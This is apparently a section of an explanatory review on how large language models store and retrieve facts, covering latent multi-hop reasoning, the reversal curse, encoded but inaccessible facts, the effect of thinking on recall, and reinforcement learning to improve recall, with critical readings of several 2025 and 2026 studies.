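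### From Dallas to Austin

Large models can sometimes combine facts from their weights without writing out the intermediate steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used attribution graphs, which estimate how features inside a model influence each other and the answer. The graph included a step that represented "Texas", which the prompt doesn't mention. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

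The replacement produced a specific, predictable answer, which is good evidence of a second lookup that starts from the state. But Balesni and colleagues point out that the model also had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Texts often mention the two cities together, so a correct answer alone wouldn't show that the model had used Texas. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore drop questions whose first entity and answer may have appeared together in training.

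Using invented facts rules out shortcuts. In another experiment by Balesni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B learned that a made-up person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name that language's creator or release year. It answered about 20 percent of such questions correctly without writing out the intermediate step. It knew only about 65 percent of the second facts, such as who created Scala, so it used perhaps a third of those it knew. The model had seen Scala in many roles during its original training, which may be why this worked when combining two invented facts didn't.

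More recent models do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post from January 2026, Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. They had to answer immediately, and always giving the most common answer would score less than 5 percent.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
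| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The Gemini scores are less certain than the others because users can't switch off that model's written reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but the model could have used hidden reasoning in some of the others.

Appending the numbers from 1 to 300 to the question raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46 to 60 percent. The extra tokens give the model more positions to work at in parallel, which may help it find the bridge earlier. They can't send a late result back to an early layer, because they are fixed in advance and pass through the same layers in the same order.

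The hops may not always happen in sequence. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. For four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the end of the prompt at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge became readable at the subject, at layer 5.6. They found no such reversal for two-hop questions. They suggest that early layers recall many likely answers at once and later attention layers select among them. This resembles how models add up partial evidence when recalling a single fact. Even when a plausible answer appears early, the model may still need the bridges to confirm it.

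### Does flexible recall have to go through the prompt?

These results may mean that a model can use a fact flexibly only if it first brings the fact into the prompt and then attends to it. Greenblatt's work compares facts in the weights with facts in the prompt fairly directly. From memory, Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, so it answered less than a third of two-hop questions correctly. When the prompt contained tables of all the possible facts for each hop, and repeated both the tables and the question, it answered two- and three-hop questions perfectly and more than 75 percent of four-hop ones correctly. The tables also supply facts the model may not know, but a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

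Writing out the bridge has a similar effect. Once "John Lennon" appears in the text, the model processes it from the first layer, as it would if a user had typed it. This solves both the layer-order problem and the mismatch between answers and subjects.

But the claim is too strong as a general rule. The Dallas example and the Scala experiment show that a model can combine facts even when the bridge isn't in the prompt, and some of the models in earlier sections learned to reverse facts in their weights. Having the facts in the prompt isn't always enough either. A November 2026 paper in Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* series gave models three people's birth years, then three statements, each saying that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three. Models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, didn't reliably beat the 33.3 percent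 expected from guessing when asked for the birth year of one of these other people.

The model also has to recall a fact before it can write it into the prompt. In a two-hop question, each step starts from a name the model already has, so it can write down "John Lennon" and use that name for the next step. If it has to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son but can only recall their relationship from Tom Cruise's name, it has no obvious way to start. A search engine could find a sentence that mentions both from either name, because it searches the text itself.

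## When a model fails to give a fact, is the fact missing or out of reach?

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model never stored the fact or stored it and couldn't retrieve it from that question. The reversal curse shows that a model can fail to give a fact it has stored, since a model that can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son may still be able to name Tom Cruise's mother. To tell missing facts from inaccessible ones, researchers ask for the same fact in several ways, some very close to the training text.

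### Memorised but no use for answering questions

Allen-Zhu and Li also used their invented biographies to test whether models could answer direct questions. In the simplest version, the models read one biography per person, each with six sentences always in the same order, starting with the name and birth date. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, such as what Anya Briar Forger studied, and tested them on questions about the other half.

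The models had memorised the biographies. Given the preceding text, they predicted the first token of each attribute with more than 99 percent accuracy. But they answered only 9.7 percent of the new questions correctly. They did best on birth dates, at 33 percent, probably because the birth date came straight after the name. A model with 682 million weights that read every biography 1,350 times did no better, and neither did any of the fine-tuning settings that the researchers tried. More varied biographies made a large difference:

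| Biographies for each person | New questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read each attribute from the model's last layer at several points in the biography. In models that had seen one biography per person, a classifier identified the employer only 2 percent of the time, about as often as by guessing, until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100 percent. In models trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, classifiers could read all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them.

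When the biographies always gave the facts in the same order, the model learned to recall the employer from the name together with the birth date, birth city, university and subject, but a question supplies only the name. Similarly, models trained on reversed biographies could produce a name from all six attributes but not from the birth date alone. The model can recite Anya's employer, so the information is in its weights, but there may be no link to it from her name alone.

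The models could learn such links if they got the right training early enough. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the main training, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6 percent, even though each person had only one biography. Varying the biographies of only some people also improved answers about the rest. These results suggest that the models learned to link attributes to names in general.

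### Encoded facts and known facts

Most facts a commercial model learns appear in more than one text, so its failures may not look like these. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 Google and OpenAI models on WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. In the title, an empty shelf is a fact the model never stored, and a lost key is a stored fact it can't access.

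One of the pages describes how three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The direct question asks for the bassist, whose name comes later on the page, and the reverse question asks for the band. Each model answered every question eight times and passed a question if more than half of the answers that could be graded were correct.

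A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests that supply all the text before the answer, typically about 100 words. One test asks the model to continue the passage, and the other adds a question about what comes next. The model has to respond without thinking, meaning it can't write out intermediate text before the answer. A fact counts as known if the model passes all four questions asked without the passage. Two are direct and two are reverse, and each pair has one question worded like the page and one in everyday language. The table gives percentages of all facts.

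| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

The last three columns cover encoded facts only. The paper gives the share of facts that the strongest models fail to recall without thinking as 25 to 33 percent in one place and 26 to 34 percent in another. Adding the last two columns gives 25.8 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 33.7 percent for GPT-5. The study dates from early 2026, and its newest models were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, so the figures may not hold for current models.

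Calderon and colleagues conclude that these models' factual errors now come mostly from recall, and that making a model larger helps it store facts more than it helps it recall them. Their Gemma results don't really support the second conclusion. The share of facts that were encoded but not recalled rose with size, from 13 to 32 percent, but the larger models had also encoded more facts that they could then fail to recall. Without thinking, the smallest Gemma recalled about 6 percent of the facts it had encoded, and the largest recalled about 47 percent.

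The definitions also create part of the gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four questions. A model with an independent 92 percent chance of passing each question would pass all four only 72 percent of the time. Some of the "lost" facts are therefore ones the model can give in answer to three of the four questions.

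### What it means to complete a passage

A hundred words of context can also contain clues to the answer. The page on the band Love and Money gives its city, its decade and the names of three other members before it mentions the bassist. Calderon and colleagues used a language model to filter out answers that were easy to guess, but a strong model may still be able to infer some of the rest. Gemma 3 1B passed the encoding test for 14 percent of facts but counted as knowing roughly 1 percent. Some of those passes are probably guesses, but even a small model may have memorised part of Wikipedia, so we can't treat 14 percent as the rate of successful guessing. Passages about events after a model's training would make a better control, since the model could complete them only from clues.

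Even if the model isn't guessing, the test shows only that the passage leads to the answer. The models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on one biography per person would have passed it for nearly every fact, although no amount of fine-tuning taught them to answer from a name. Those models probably never had a route from the question to the fact, whereas "lost keys" suggests that a route exists and the model can't find it.

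Dinh and colleagues, who also ran the experiments that swapped keys and values between prompts, tested which words in a passage act as cues. They used passages from out-of-copyright books that models could continue word for word, giving the model 512 tokens of text and having it recall the next 40. For each book they picked 20 keywords, such as "dormouse", "caterpillar" and "melancholy" for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. They then set these words' keys to zero in a few attention heads, leaving the words themselves in the text.

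In most of the models, zeroing the keywords harmed recall more than zeroing an equal number of random words. The exceptions were the two Llama 2 models, where the choice of words made almost no difference. In OLMo 2, where every head was changed, zeroing the keywords sharply reduced recall, but zeroing random words had little effect.

Other words can still attend to a word whose key has been zeroed, although the paper says they can't. A zero key has a score of 0 with every query, and softmax still gives that score some weight. If the word's usual score was negative, the head will attend to it more than before. Zeroing the key removes the match between query and key, which makes it a better test of retrieval than blocking the words altogether.

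Dinh and colleagues see their results as support for the encoding specificity principle, a theory from psychology that recall works best when the cues resemble those present during learning. The biography experiments fit that principle too. The keyword result is weaker evidence, because "Alice" matters for continuing any text about Alice, memorised or not. Repeating the test on passages the models had not memorised would show how much of the damage is specific to recall.

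### Rare facts

If recall depends on the cues in the training text, it should be worse for facts that appear in few texts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5 percent of the popular facts and 94.5 percent of the rare ones. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6 percent of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3 percent of the encoded rare ones. The other leading models showed the same pattern, but in the three smallest Gemma models the gap in encoding was at least as important as the gap in recall.

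A popular fact probably appears in many documents, in different wordings and orders like the varied biographies, while a rare one may appear on a single page. Page views measure how often people read a page, not how many training documents contain the fact, so this is only indirect evidence. The wording of the question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. That doesn't contradict the biography experiments, which varied the wording of the training text rather than the questions.

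### Reverse questions

All the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74 percent. With thinking, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. The direct questions might have an advantage because they have the same answer as the encoding test, but the pattern was the same when Calderon and colleagues included facts the models had not encoded.

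A score of 74 percent is far above the near-zero scores in the original reversal experiments, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 can reverse what it learned. The study defines direction by the order of names on one Wikipedia page, and other texts may give the same fact in the opposite order. Some reverse questions also contain a second cue. For example, a model that links Friends Again to Love and Money could answer which band Bobby Paterson formed "with three guys from Friends Again" without knowing anything about Paterson.

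We estimate from the published figures that GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 65 percent of the facts it had encoded, only the direct questions for about 18 percent, only the reverse ones for 9 percent, and neither pair for 8 percent. If success in the two directions were independent, it would have passed all four for about 61 percent. If it had passed the direct questions whenever it passed the reverse ones, the figure would have been 74 percent. The result is much closer to independence, which fits the earlier evidence that models store the two directions as separate entries. It isn't proof, because a confusing question could cause a failure in one direction even if both relied on the same entry.

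Calderon and colleagues instead infer from multiple-choice tests of 13 models that the models have learned the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. With four options to choose from, nine of the models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both.

That doesn't follow, because the options supply the missing cue. The choices for the Paterson question are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model that can recall a bassist only when given the band can try each band in turn and pick the one whose bassist is Paterson.

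Lin and colleagues' experiments with invented celebrities suggest that models do something like this. Those models could usually pick the right name for a description if the name had come first in training, but did little better than guessing if the description had come first. A two-way link between name and description should have worked in either order. So should a simple memory that the two had appeared together, which Lin and colleagues considered as an alternative explanation.

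Recognising an answer is also statistically easier than producing it, because the right answer has fewer wrong ones to beat. In the earlier example of a matrix with 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 associations, the right answer usually loses to at least one of the 99,999 wrong ones. Against only three of them, it wins about 96 percent of the time. A link can therefore be strong enough for multiple choice but far too weak for an open question. Success at multiple choice may reflect a weak reverse link or a good direct one, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

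### How thinking helps

Thinking can help a model recall a single fact, though the reason is less obvious than for a two-hop question, where the model can write down the bridge. When models trained to think before answering did so, they could answer questions about 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but didn't know directly, compared with at most 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. Their answers also became more consistent from one try to the next, so thinking doesn't work merely by producing a wider range of guesses. Gemma models, which had no such training and were only prompted to reason step by step, answered more questions correctly at least once, but were less consistently correct.

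In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by testing Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of 1,000 factual questions each, and found two mechanisms.

One reason reasoning helps a model recall facts is that it gives the model extra computation. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates. Real reasoning gave 27.9 and 56.9 percent, so meaningless text produced most of the improvement on a single try. Real reasoning had a clearer advantage when the model got many tries and only one had to be right. A single "Let me think." helped less than repeating it, and on SimpleQA-Verified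 the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens let the model get around the network's limited depth. That may be true of real reasoning, where each new token carries a result back to the first layer. But filler text, like the string of numbers in the two-hop experiments, can only give the model more positions for parallel computation.

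The other mechanism is priming, in which related facts make the right one easier to recall. Without reasoning, the model named "Jitari Malla" as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model the facts it had written down, except that Birendra was the tenth. It still answered correctly, but failed when given filler text of similar length instead. Across both sets of questions, lists of recalled facts helped more than filler. On EntityQuestions, such a list alone worked as well as the full reasoning.

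The list of kings resembles the text in which a model might have learned about the tenth king, so priming may work much like the encoding test, except that the model writes the passage itself, and what it writes can be unhelpful. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4 percent of the time when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 26.4 percent when at least one was false. Much of that difference arises because hard questions lead to more errors in both the reasoning and the final answer, but a smaller difference remained across repeated tries at the same question.

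Thinking might also narrow the gap between direct and reverse questions, even if the model has no link that works in both directions. The reasoning that Gekhman and colleagues examined often listed candidate answers and rarely contained step-by-step deductions. A model asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could list famous actors and recall each one's mother until it reached Tom Cruise. This turns a reverse question into several direct ones, but it works only if the list includes the right name. Nobody has measured how often models do this.

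### Training a model to recall

If a model has stored facts but often fails to retrieve them, training should be able to improve recall without teaching new facts. Two studies from 2026 tried this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own right answers instead of showing it text to imitate. In the version they used, the model answers each question several times, and training makes answers with above-average rewards for that group more likely. If one of eight answers is right and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the average is 0.125. Training then makes the right answer more likely, with a weight of +0.875, and each wrong answer less likely, with a weight of −0.125. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

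In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights to answer without reasoning first. They removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30.2 to 46.4 percent, and the other two models gained 13 to 14 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers changed scores on that set by less than 3 points. Models trained on one set of questions also improved on others, so they hadn't just learned what kind of answer one test expects.

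To find out which facts reinforcement learning had made accessible, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question before this training. Of the questions the model initially got wrong, training fixed about half of those where 9 to 16 samples had been right, and 6 to 13 percent of those where none had. With 256 tries per question, the models before reinforcement learning nearly matched the trained ones. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes unlikely right answers more likely, rather than adding facts.

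That is plausible, since the training never supplied the tested facts. But one right answer in 256 tries is weak evidence that the model had stored the fact. A model with a 1 percent chance of guessing the right year on each try would get it at least once about 92 percent of the time. The answers that became the model's first choice after training are better evidence, because guessing alone would have to improve a great deal to produce them.

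Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on trivia questions, letting it reason before answering. The training raised its score on new trivia questions from 60.1 to 70.0 percent and its score on Natural Questions from 30.7 to 34.9 percent. Its reasoning became only slightly longer, from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and didn't look clearly better. The trained model often just reached the right answer sooner. As in the other study, the training may have strengthened direct recall more than it improved the search.

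Neither study achieved a meaningful gain on SimpleQA, where the models answered about 3 to 5 percent of questions correctly before reinforcement learning. With so few right answers to reward, the training can do little, whether the facts are missing or very hard to reach. The same problem might arise with the models that learned one biography per person. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a weak link from a name to a fact, but a model with no such link would first have to produce the right answer by chance.
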